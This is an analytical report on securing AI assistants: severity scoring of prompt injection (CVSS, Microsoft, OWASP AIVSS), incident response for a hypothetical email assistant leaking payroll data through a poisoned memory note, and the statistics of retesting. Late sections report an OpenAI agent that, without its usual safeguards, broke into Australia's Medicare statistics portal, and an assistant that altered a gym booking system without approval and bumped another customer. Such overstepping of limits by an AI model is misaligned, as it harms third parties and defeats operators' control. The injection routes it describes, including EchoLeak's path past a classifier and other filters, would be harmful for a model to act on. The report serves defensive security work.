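A company choosing a model for its email assistant can't tell from the Arena or Cisco's study whether the model that did best in the Arena would also do best in its product, because both tested models without the safeguards and custom software of a real product.

Four models appear in both studies, and their rankings don't carry over reliably from one to the other. In the Arena, all three Claude models resisted attacks better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but in Cisco's multi-turn test Nova 2 Lite did better than all three. The Claude models kept the same order in both, with Opus 4.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though their multi-turn rates were between 11% and 14%, too close to distinguish with Cisco's sample. The Arena tested injected instructions, while many of Cisco's attacks sought harmful text, so a model may be better at resisting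 one than the other. If so, a buyer would need the ranking for the relevant kind of attack.

Researchers could settle the question by testing the same models in several real products, with equal attacker effort and knowledge of the target. Attackers would have to develop new attacks for each combination of model and product, because the Arena's reruns show how much a fixed set of attacks can favour a strong model. The researchers would also have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's for every model, and test each product with its filters on and off.

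Such a study would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 4%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent attempts on each model in each product. Testing five models in ten products would take about 55,000 attempts, a fifth of the number in the Arena. Automated attackers could make that many, but people would still have to label enough responses to measure the judge's errors.

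Part of this evidence may come from future rounds of the Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues hope to update every quarter. They plan to test models with reasoning both on and off, spread the scenarios more evenly and base more of them on records of real use. These changes would make the ranking fairer and the scenarios more realistic. But nobody could check the ranking against what happens to customers unless companies opened their products to testers or published enough of their own test results.

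## Whether likelihood belongs in a severity rating

A company that can't repair every finding at once usually prioritizes them by *severity*, a rating that determines how urgently engineers handle a finding. Suppose testers have established, with a judge they trust, that an outsider's message makes the email assistant send out a payroll file in 2% of attempts, without anyone having to approve the email. Each leak does the same damage whatever the success rate, so the company has to decide whether the low rate should reduce the severity. Published schemes differ on this.

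### What ordinary severity scores count

Most security teams score flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *From Description to Score* (2025) describes CVSS as a measure of a flaw's intrinsic severity, not of the risk it poses in a particular setting. The base score already counts ease of attack as part of severity. Part of it reflects what a successful attacker could read, change or block, and the rest reflects how hard the attack is, including whether the attacker can work remotely, what access they need, and whether a victim has to do something.

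None of these metrics records how often an attack succeeds. The closest, *attack requirements* in version 4.0, has only two values. Assessors choose "present" if an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as winning a race between two operations, and so may need several tries. An attack that works 2% of the time could get the same value as one that works 60% of the time.

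Rating likelihood separately doesn't necessarily help. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores the same threats to language-model products with CVSS 3.1 and with an older OWASP method that combines likelihood and impact. The OWASP method usually gave higher severity levels, and it rated six threats Critical while CVSS rated none that high. But most types of jailbreak received the same severity because their impact and ease of attack were scored the same.

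### Microsoft's table of outcomes

Microsoft publishes the severity table its staff use as a guideline for triaging reports about AI systems. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click, the rating drops to Important. The payroll leak would get one of these two ratings at any success rate, whereas OpenAI's 50% rule would exclude it from a bounty.

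It is less clear which of the two applies, because Microsoft doesn't explain in the table whether an ordinary request counts as interaction. The employee never clicks on the outsider's message but does ask for a summary of the inbox. If the assistant summarised the mail automatically every morning, the leak would need no interaction and would be Critical.

Likelihood still affects the rating. If an attack requires the victim to click, the victim may not, which is one reason to rate it lower. Staff also consider ease of exploitation during triage, although Microsoft doesn't state how much this can change a rating. For attacks that infer facts about a model's training data, the definition requires the attacker to reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". An inference attack that is nearly always wrong therefore doesn't qualify, even though a prompt injection that nearly always fails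 can be Critical. This difference is reasonable because an attacker can't rely on an inference that is usually wrong, whereas an outsider whose message works once in 50 attempts still gets the whole payroll file.

Microsoft gives content failures no severity rating. If an employee coaxes the assistant into writing a threatening letter, Microsoft's staff decide only whether the failure is in scope for investigation. They consider how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the product. Staff with two such failures in scope can't use the table to choose between them. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and says the classifications may change.

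Barlow (2026) argues in *Beyond CVSS* that content failures need their own scale, because hateful text can damage a company without any breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same text would do more harm in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page, so each customer should define its own worst cases. Barlow thinks CVSS still works for a chatbot that reveals another customer's order, and by the same reasoning it would work for the payroll leak. For content failures, Barlow wants bounties to reward repeatability and real-world exposure as well as severity, so likelihood would affect the payment. Barlow's employer, Intigriti, runs bug bounties and designs such scales with its customers, so it benefits if companies accept the argument.

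AI developers have also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would grade them on the capability an attacker gains, their scope, and how easy they are to deploy. Ease of deployment is a kind of likelihood, but it differs from a success rate, because a published jailbreak that anyone could paste into a chat might still fail 98% of the time.

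### Impact first, likelihood second

In its February 2026 post, Microsoft argued against risk managers' traditional practice of ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. It held that multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood "often creates false comfort", because one-in-a-million failures can recur daily in the largest products. Microsoft would set priorities by impact and use likelihood to decide how to respond. People can review rare but severe failures and escalate them by hand, while frequent failures need automated controls.

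The one-in-a-million example is a weak argument against multiplying severity by likelihood. The figure is a chance per interaction, so a company that wants to know the harm per day should first multiply it by the number of interactions per day. Leaving out that number makes the ranking wrong, and a company can correct the error without ignoring likelihood.

Two other arguments support Microsoft's approach better. First, attackers control the number of malicious messages, which can go from none to thousands once someone publishes a technique, so last year's count may be a poor guide to this year's. Second, multiplying probability by loss treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. A large company might not care which it faced, but a small one might not survive losing $10 million.

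However, impact alone can't rank every flaw. Suppose the company has one engineer free this week and two flaws that could each expose the payroll file. An attack through calendar invitations works half the time, and an attack through attachments works 0.1% of the time. If both flaws are equally easy to repair, the engineer should start with the invitations, but a rating based only on impact would be the same for both. Microsoft doesn't explain how to break such ties.

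Manual review is also a poor response to some rare failures, such as a payroll leak, which is irreversible. A person would have to step in before the assistant sends anything. Microsoft's post recommends human approval for irreversible actions, which would cover even a very rare leak.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, builds on CVSS 4.0. The current version appears to be 0.8, which *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced on March 19. AIVSS is based on the premise that a flaw does more harm in a system that can plan, remember and act than in a passive program, because the agent has a larger blast radius.

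An assessor starts with the CVSS base score, B, and then rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- autonomy;
- access to tools;
- control through natural language;
- use of context;
- non-determinism;
- opacity;
- memory that persists;
- changing identity;
- interaction with other agents;
- ability to modify itself.

If F is the sum of these ratings, then

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M.

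The ten features add part of the difference between the base score and 10. T is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1.00 with weak defences or none, 0.83 with partial defences, and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent searches, and the agent leaks internal company data. The base score is 5.8, which is Medium. The ten ratings add up to 7.5, a working attack exists, and there are no effective defences, so the score is

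5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.9,

which is High. The largest increase among the ten examples is for an attacker who gradually shifts a long-running assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. That scenario rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises companies in such cases to restrict what the agent can do, because patching the underlying flaw would barely lower the risk.

OWASP warns that the scores are ranks, so the difference in harm between 5.0 and 6.0 may not equal the difference between 9.0 and 10.0. Assessors therefore shouldn't average scores across findings or use decimals to rank findings within a band. For example, they should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent because both are Critical. OWASP considers a difference meaningful if it crosses a band boundary, as with 6.8 (Medium) and 7.2 (High).

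The formula adds ten ratings that are only ranks, which assumes that a step from 0 to 0.5 on opacity matters as much as a step from 0.5 to 1 on autonomy. OWASP cites a survey of its contributors to support a weighted approach, but the formula weights all ten features equally.

The formula can only raise a score until it accounts for defences. The ten examples have CVSS scores in all four bands, from Low to Critical. Their final scores put seven in Critical and three in High, so a company with similar findings would learn less about which to fix first. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, SSVC, to help companies use the bands to decide on repairs.

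The value of M for strong defences is a judgement too. OWASP set it at 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their defences work.

### Variability is different from a failure rate

OWASP defines non-determinism as variation in an agent's output or actions for identical input. A rule-based system, or one with a fixed random seed, scores 0. An agent whose variation stays within strict guardrails scores 0.5, and one with high variation and weak guardrails scores 1.

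This rating measures how much an assistant's behaviour varies, not how often an attack works. An assistant that leaks the payroll file on every attempt doesn't vary at all. One that leaks it in 2% of attempts varies as much as one that leaks it in 98%, because each departs from its usual behaviour one time in 50.

In the poisoned database example, a more reliable attack gets a lower score. OWASP rates the agent 0.5 for non-determinism, noting that there is some variation but that this kind of injection "is reliable". If the attack had been erratic and the assessor had entered 1, the score would have been 9.1, or Critical.

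Variability can still be a concern because it makes repairs harder to confirm. OWASP goes further and calls for a shift "from 'exploitability' to 'probability' in assessment", but the formula has no place to enter a probability. OWASP also sets the CVSS attack requirements metric to "none" in all ten examples, including several whose outcomes it describes as probabilistic.

For the email assistant, assume a base score of 7.0 and a total of 4.5 for the other nine features. With a demonstrated attack and no defences, the score is 8.3 if non-determinism is 0 and 8.6 if it is 1. The schemes would then treat a rare leak and a certain one as follows:

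| Scheme | File leaks in 2% of attempts | File leaks in every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's severity table | Critical or Important, depending on whether the employee's request counts as interaction | The same, though staff may consider the attack easier to exploit |
| Microsoft's February post | High priority; people may review and escalate cases by hand | High priority; automated controls |
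| OWASP's AIVSS | 8.6 (High) if the assessor rates non-determinism as 1 | 8.3 (High) if the assessor applies the definition strictly |

An assessor might give both assistants a 1 because both are built on language models. The assistants would then get the same score, even though one leaks 50 times as often as the other.

A repair that makes the leak rarer may also have little effect on the score. Suppose engineers train the model to resist the attack, and the attack's success rate drops from 10% to 0.1%. The base score and the ten features stay the same. An assessor might count the training as a partial defence, which would lower the score from 8.6 to 7.1, but the rating would still be High. OWASP doesn't specify the success rate at which a defence counts as partial or strong, so two assessors with the same test results could choose different values.

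### Whether raters agree

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people apply AIVSS. It catalogued 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments, and one person scored them all. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated a sample of 25. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated one of two sets of ten. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten features, and the researchers calculated the scores.

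Pairs of raters put a threat in the same band 92.3% of the time. The raters matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so 25 threats are too few to establish whether agreement is moderate or nearly perfect.

The result may not carry over to the current version. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS base score and the feature total. One of their threats, in which an agent reuses a payment authorisation, had a base score of 8.9 and a feature total of 4.0. The old formula gave 6.3 (Medium), while the new one gives 9.3 (Critical) for the same numbers. The list of features has changed slightly, but most of the difference comes from the formula.

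They also gave raters a stricter rule than OWASP's, reserving non-determinism for attacks that depend partly on a language model's decision. The paper reports agreement on the final bands but not on this rating alone. Even perfect agreement would show only that raters apply the scheme consistently. They could all still score a reliable attack lower than an erratic one.

CVSS has long had problems with consistency. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85% of evaluators found it inconsistent, although 80% still considered it useful. Any disagreement about the CVSS base carries over into the AIVSS score.

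Scores that measure different things also give different priorities. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with three other systems for ordinary software flaws and finds that they agree about as often as chance would predict. One of the three, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, so a flaw can reasonably rank high on CVSS and low on EPSS, or the reverse. A single combined number would hide such differences. The 2% for the email assistant is a different kind of likelihood, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A company would need both likelihoods, along with the number of attempts, to estimate how many leaks to expect.

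### What evidence would settle the matter

An inexpensive experiment could show how much likelihood affects ratings now. Researchers could give triage staff reports of the payroll leak that differ only in the stated success rate, 2% or 50%. If the ratings differed, staff would be counting likelihood even when the written scheme doesn't mention it. For AIVSS, researchers could compare assessors' ratings for non-determinism with measured failure rates on the same agents, and check whether the assessors agree with one another.

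Finding out which scheme leads to better repairs would be harder. Researchers would need a large set of findings with known success rates, rated under each scheme, and a record of the harm that followed. They would also have to account for companies repairing the findings they rate highest, which prevents the harm those ratings predict. They could compare incidents that happened before each repair, but companies would have to share how many attacks they received, how many succeeded and how much harm each caused.

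Even then, the most severe failures might be too rare for researchers to observe. If a company has a 1% chance of a catastrophic leak in a given year, researchers who followed 100 companies for a year would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would be little evidence against Microsoft's advice to prioritize severe failures even when they are rare.

Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because companies differ in how much they are willing to risk. Two companies could accept the same estimates for the payroll leak and still disagree about whether to fix it before a more frequent but less harmful fault.

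## How threat models are rebuilt and fixes checked during an incident

Suppose that, to fix the flaw its testers found, the company disables the assistant's sending tool whenever the input includes a message from a stranger. A month later, a payroll file still reaches an outsider. The company has to stop further leaks, find out how this one happened, and correct a threat model that evidently missed a route, even though the failure may not recur while anyone is watching.

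### What stands in for a replay

In a spring 2026 post on incident response, Microsoft describes the cycle of replaying and patching that responders have relied on for decades. Replaying an incident lets them change one thing at a time. For example, if a file still leaks after they delete a suspicious message, that message wasn't the cause.

Deleting a message and rerunning the application once is a poor test when an attack succeeds 2% of the time. If that run is clean, responders have learned almost nothing, because 98% of runs are clean even with the message present.

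Responders therefore depend on records from the original run. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which comes from an open project of the standards body OASIS, calls it essential to keep the model's raw output, because the same input will not generally produce it again. For the email assistant, the records it recommends would answer these questions:

| Record | What it can settle |
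|---|---|
| System prompt and user's request | Whether the employee asked the assistant to send anything |
| Retrieved messages and files, and a copy of the memory | Whose text reached the model |
| Raw output | Whether the model generated the call to the sending tool |
| Log of tool calls | Which file left, when, and for which address |
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
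| User and session identifiers, with times | Which other sessions received the same text |

A company could easily keep too little if it follows only the framework's main list of attributes to log, which has no field for temperature or the contents of memory. The framework's forensics advice is to keep every parameter used with the model, which includes temperature, and one of its sample response plans gives analysts a snapshot of the memory.

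Suppose the company kept all of this. The log of Thursday's session contains the employee's request, a stored note and a call to the sending tool, but no outside mail. The assistant had saved the note on Monday, copying part of a stranger's calendar invitation. The repair worked on Monday because the assistant had no sending tool while the invitation was in its input. On Thursday the input contained the note but not the invitation, so the tool was available again.

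Responders can now accept that the leak happened without reproducing it, although a bug bounty would usually require reproduction. They can also replay the recorded tool call, which will send the file every time, and give the saved input to the same model version 500 times to estimate how often it generates that call. If they see no leaks in 500 runs, the log is still proof that one occurred, but responders should suspect that the saved input is incomplete or that the model has changed.

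Containing an incident can destroy these records. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting an assistant's memory and purging its conversation history, but only after making forensic copies. Without a copy, Monday's note would be lost. Microsoft gives containment priority over investigation but has the two run in parallel. A team can follow both by first taking a step that erases nothing, such as switching off the sending tool, and clearing the memory only after copying it.

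The framework also suggests lowering the temperature to contain incidents in simple chatbots. This could backfire, because an attack that succeeds more than half the time may succeed more often at a lower temperature.

Many teams will use a language model to read the logs, and both the Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) describe uses for AI in investigations. But the log of this leak contains the stranger's instructions, so a model that summarises it is exposed to the same injection. The coalition warns that attackers may target such tools and recommends running them in an isolated environment.

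### Assets, entry points and causes

Before the leak, the company's threat model probably listed payroll files as an asset, incoming mail as the route, and a tool with too much freedom as the cause. Current guidance on AI incidents would expand all three entries.

To identify the affected assets, OWASP has responders define the blast radius at the start of containment. It includes data, affected model versions, applications that rely on the assistant's output, downstream AI systems, and decisions people made because of that output. If the stranger's text also distorted Monday's summary, an employee may have accepted a false deadline or paid an invoice, which restoring the payroll file's permissions wouldn't undo.

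The Coalition for Secure AI sorts applications by architecture, from a basic chatbot to an agent that retrieves documents. Each added component gives attackers another entry point and responders something else to isolate. Responders can quarantine a document source, reset a memory or disable a tool. The email assistant has all three components, so its threat model would need to list each one separately.

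OWASP describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that crossed several such boundaries. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Copilot leak sensitive information without the user clicking anything. The attack got past a classifier meant to catch injections, a safeguard that removed links, and a browser policy that restricted where data could go. Microsoft patched the flaw, and OWASP reports that no customers were compromised. A threat model that assumed any one of these defences would stop the attack would have been wrong, even though all three were in place.

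The cause is the hardest part to revise. Microsoft warns that harmful behaviour can come from training data, fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved text acting together, so an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. Thursday's leak had at least four:

- a memory that accepted text from a stranger;
- a repair that checked only for outside mail in the current session;
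- a model that sometimes followed the stored instruction;
- a sending tool that accepted any recipient.

If any one of them had been absent, this leak would not have happened. Engineers can remove the first, second and fourth with ordinary code, so they have a practical reason to start with those. But if they record only those three as causes, whoever next revises the threat model may assume that the AI model resists such instructions.

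Some incidents have no attacker, and a threat model organised entirely around adversaries leaves them out. OWASP cites the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on it.

Companies can also make the mistake of treating such failures as separate from security. In *Expect the unexpected*, a talk from Google's Trust & Safety team, Kumakaw distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. The payroll leak is both, so if the security team and the AI team each handle only their own kind, the security team may fix the permissions while the AI team adjusts the model, and neither may check the memory that connected them. OWASP lists signs of both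 kinds of compromise together for each layer of the system, which suits mixed cases better.

### When teams update the threat model

The three documents put this work at different points:

| Guidance | Before an incident | Update to the threat model | Related work while the incident is live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Threat modelling for each architecture | Under improvement and lessons learned | "Real-time learning" across all stages, an idea from NIST |
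| OWASP | A risk register with impact, likelihood and speed | After the incident, root causes and lessons go into the register | Mapping the blast radius early in containment |
| Microsoft | Planning who responds and how | No mention of threat models | A search for related cases in the first 24 hours |

Responders who want to revise a threat model during an incident have to assemble the procedure themselves. OWASP's blast-radius exercise provides part of it: the team uses its asset inventory and network diagrams to trace where the harm could have spread. NIST's idea of learning in real time, which the Coalition for Secure AI adopts, is also consistent with revising the model during the incident. But the coalition recommends holding the review meeting within one to two weeks of resolving the incident, and its detailed instructions for that phase cover architecture, controls and playbooks but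 don't mention the threat model.

A team that delays updating its threat model can miss other victims, because the model determines what the team searches for in its logs on the first day. If the team still believes that attacks arrive by email and work within one session, it will search for sessions that contain both a stranger's message and a call to the sending tool. Thursday's session contains no stranger's message, so this search would miss every other leak of the same kind.

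There is also a good argument for waiting, because early explanations are often wrong and a team that rewrites the threat model on Thursday evening may lead everyone to investigate the wrong cause. Responders can reduce this risk by noting the evidence for each change. They might record the route through stored notes as confirmed by logs, calendar invitations as the source in one case, and shared files as a possible source that nobody has checked. They could then use the review two weeks later to decide which entries to keep.

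### The first hour, the first day and the repair at source

Microsoft divides repairs after an AI incident into three stages, because a team may not be able to immediately verify a change to a model or its safeguards.

Within the first hour, the team tries to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. The email assistant's owners could switch off the sending tool for everyone and block mail to the outsider's address without first understanding the leak.

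*Fan out and strengthen.* Over the next 24 hours, the team looks for wider patterns and extends its protections, which may involve thousands of related items. Here, the team has to find every stored note that came from outside text, in all employees' accounts, and every later session that used one. Microsoft considers automation essential at this stage because people can't read that much in time. It also schedules breaks and structured handovers for staff who have to look at violent or exploitative material, since exhausted responders make poorer decisions.

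The team then fixes the problem at its source by updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the system. Microsoft accepts that this takes longer, since the earlier stages have given the team time. The assistant's engineers might label every note with its origin and withhold the sending tool from any session that uses a note from an outside source.

Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs a necessary stopgap but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. It considers classifiers and systemic fixes the lasting answer, although a classifier can also miss a reworded message.

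OWASP sets a much faster pace in its example for critical incidents, with 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the malicious component or address the root cause, and eight hours to restore the service. The 15-minute target is compatible with Microsoft's first hour. Four hours might be enough to withdraw a tool or restore an earlier configuration, but is unlikely to be enough to find several contributing causes, retrain a classifier and show that it works. A company that writes the four-hour limit into a contract gives its engineers a reason to declare the root cause fixed after a few clean runs.

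### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that nobody had attacked broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs, and found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a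 list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

These are the main dates, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
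|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
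| 24 September | News outlets report the government's disclosure | 97 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Its message then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the prime minister's complaint about the wait. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, writes that OpenAI conceded it had bungled the response. OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident".

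OpenAI let an agent with reduced safeguards reach live websites, apparently assuming that a harmless research task would lead to harmless behaviour. Services Australia offered a public interface with no login, apparently assuming that visitors would request only statistics. It also checked its inbox once a day, so it treated a warning from an AI company like any other tip.

The breach contradicted all of these assumptions. OpenAI's threat model now has to include other people's systems among the things to protect, and an agent with an ordinary task and no malicious user among the actors. It should also include the failed attempt on the health institute as a warning sign that monitoring could look for. Services Australia's own threat model needs less change because a human intruder could have used the same flaw in its server, though an automated visitor may find such flaws sooner.

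The two organisations also face different problems in checking their fixes. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability with help from penetration testers and can retest the server with ordinary methods. OpenAI must check whether its agents would still break into some other site, which may happen in only a tiny share of runs. It found this case through a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which was possible only because it still had records from June.

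White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examines the government's side, covering reporting obligations, escalation and information sharing between agencies.

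A smaller Australian case shows that a consumer's assistant can cause similar trouble. ASD (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The agency published its warning on August 11, a day after ABC News reported the case. The user wanted a place in a class but had not approved taking someone else's. A threat model that covers only misuse by outsiders would miss the harm to the customer who lost a place.

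### What a clean retest can show

After the engineers change how the email assistant handles stored notes, someone has to decide when it is safe to turn the sending tool back on. One check is enough to confirm that a rule withholds the tool, but if the engineers have also trained the model to resist malicious notes, they need many runs to test whether the training worked.

Suppose they repeat the attack n times and see no leaks. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time. For 300 independent runs,

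(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

Statisticians call the shortcut p ≈ 3/n the rule of three. The table gives exact limits and compares them with the chance that a useless repair would pass, if the attack originally worked 2% of the time:

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that a useless repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 25 | 11% | 60% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
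| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Three hundred clean runs are therefore good evidence that the repair had some effect, but they don't show that the attack has stopped working. The test would be far too small for OpenAI's agents. Even after three million clean runs, a failure rate of one in a million would still be plausible, and at that rate a billion runs would produce about a thousand failures.

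The word "independent" matters as much as the number. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 different malicious notes with ten repeats of each. If each note either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, and up to 9.5% of similar notes could still work. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repeats per note and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 158, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. It rises to about 2% if the runs are independent but the judge notices only half of the leaks.

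Teams under pressure can also pass the test by luck. A repair that leaves a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean runs. If engineers test five such repairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. They should therefore report the failed repairs along with the successful one. With one leak in 300 runs, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%, and they would need roughly 470 runs with only one leak to support the 1% limit.

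Even a large test covers only the conditions on the day it is run, so Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, with sustained testing and monitoring under varied conditions. In that time, the mailbox fills with new messages, server load rises and falls, and employees make requests that no tester thought of. Attackers may also adapt their messages to the repair.

Microsoft doesn't say how long the watch period should last, but the number of attacks the assistant faces matters more than the number of days. If two malicious messages arrive each day, 30 days without a leak amount to only 60 attempts, and a leak rate of almost 5% per attempt is still plausible. Testers could send ten harmless imitations a day, addressed to an account they control. This would add 300 attempts in the same month, under more realistic conditions than an afternoon of testing. If the provider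 updates the model on day 20, the testers should restart the count.

Live monitoring also misses leaks. If it has a 30% chance of detecting each leak, it will miss all five out of five about 17% of the time. The imitation attacks would help here too, because the testers know when they sent each one and can check whether monitoring detected any that succeeded.

### Privacy against the needs of investigators

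Investigators reconstructed Thursday's leak almost entirely from logs that a privacy officer might have refused to keep. Microsoft notes that AI systems often have strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs. Those settings leave investigators less evidence of what a user saw, what data the model accessed and how an attacker manipulated the model.

The case for minimal logging is strong. If 200 employees each ask for a morning summary of 20 messages, a complete log gains 4,000 copies of messages a day. Some contain medical details, complaints about managers or pay. Senders outside the company never agreed to have their words stored there. The log also becomes another asset to protect, because an intruder who reaches it can read the messages without tricking the assistant. OWASP acknowledges the privacy problem with storing prompts, but also recommends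 streaming "every signal" into a central log and keeping audit trails that nobody can alter. Such trails are hard to reconcile with any duty to delete personal data.

Investigators who want logs kept longer can cite the dates of the Medicare breach. A company that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have had nothing from June to examine in August. A website that kept its access logs for 90 days would have had two days left when Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability.

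Companies can limit how much they keep. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends privacy controls on prompt logs, and advises companies to set retention goals when they design a system and to rotate data when storage is limited. A company could delete the full text after a few weeks but keep tool calls, model versions and session identifiers for a year. These take little space and reveal less. OWASP suggests storing fingerprints of malicious prompts, which would let a company recognise a known attack without keeping the message. But an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if the attacker alters one character, and nobody can reconstruct the prompt from it.

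Another option is to save the full text only when something triggers an alert. This protects most employees' mail, but it would have failed on Thursday, because the stranger's invitation caused no alert on Monday and the original text might have been gone by the time the file leaked. Attacks through memory are a reason to keep at least the source of each stored note for as long as the assistant keeps the note.

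Companies will make different decisions about logging depending on what their assistants handle. A hospital and a car dealer, for example, face different risks from keeping logs. Microsoft advises deciding before an incident, because the choice gets no easier during one. After a leak, investigators will want to turn on full logging for everyone, and people will have little time to object.

### How to tell whether the rebuilt threat model is right

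The company may have misunderstood the incident even if the leaks stopped after the repair. They may have stopped because the outsider lost interest or the provider updated the model that week. To test its explanation, the team has to derive predictions from it that could turn out false.

The simplest prediction is that if the stored note caused the leak, the old version of the assistant should leak when the note is in the input and not when it is absent. If the attack succeeds 2% of the time, the team would need about 400 runs with the note and 400 without it for an 80% chance of seeing a clear difference. The team can run this test only if the company kept both the input and the old model version.

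The team can also check its explanation against old logs. In the rebuilt threat model, such leaks occur when outside text reaches a session that has the sending tool, either directly or through memory. Most such sessions will contain no leak, which is consistent with a 2% rate. But a single leak in a session with no outside text from either source would mean that the threat model is still missing a route for leaks.

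Finding missing routes before an attacker does is harder. Two teams could search independently, without seeing the rebuilt model, and compare what they find. If one finds eight routes and the other finds six, with four in common, they have ten between them. A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures would multiply eight by six and divide by four, which suggests 12 routes in total, two of which neither team found. The true total is probably higher, because a route that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

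Companies can also test a threat model against other companies' incidents, which the Coalition for Secure AI encourages them to share through MITRE ATLAS and similar projects. The email assistant's owners could check whether their new threat model already contains an equivalent of each published case. The threat model would cover EchoLeak if it listed links as a way for data to leave. It would miss the gym booking if every actor in it were still an outsider, because the assistant could cancel a colleague's meeting to make room for its user's without any outsider being involved.
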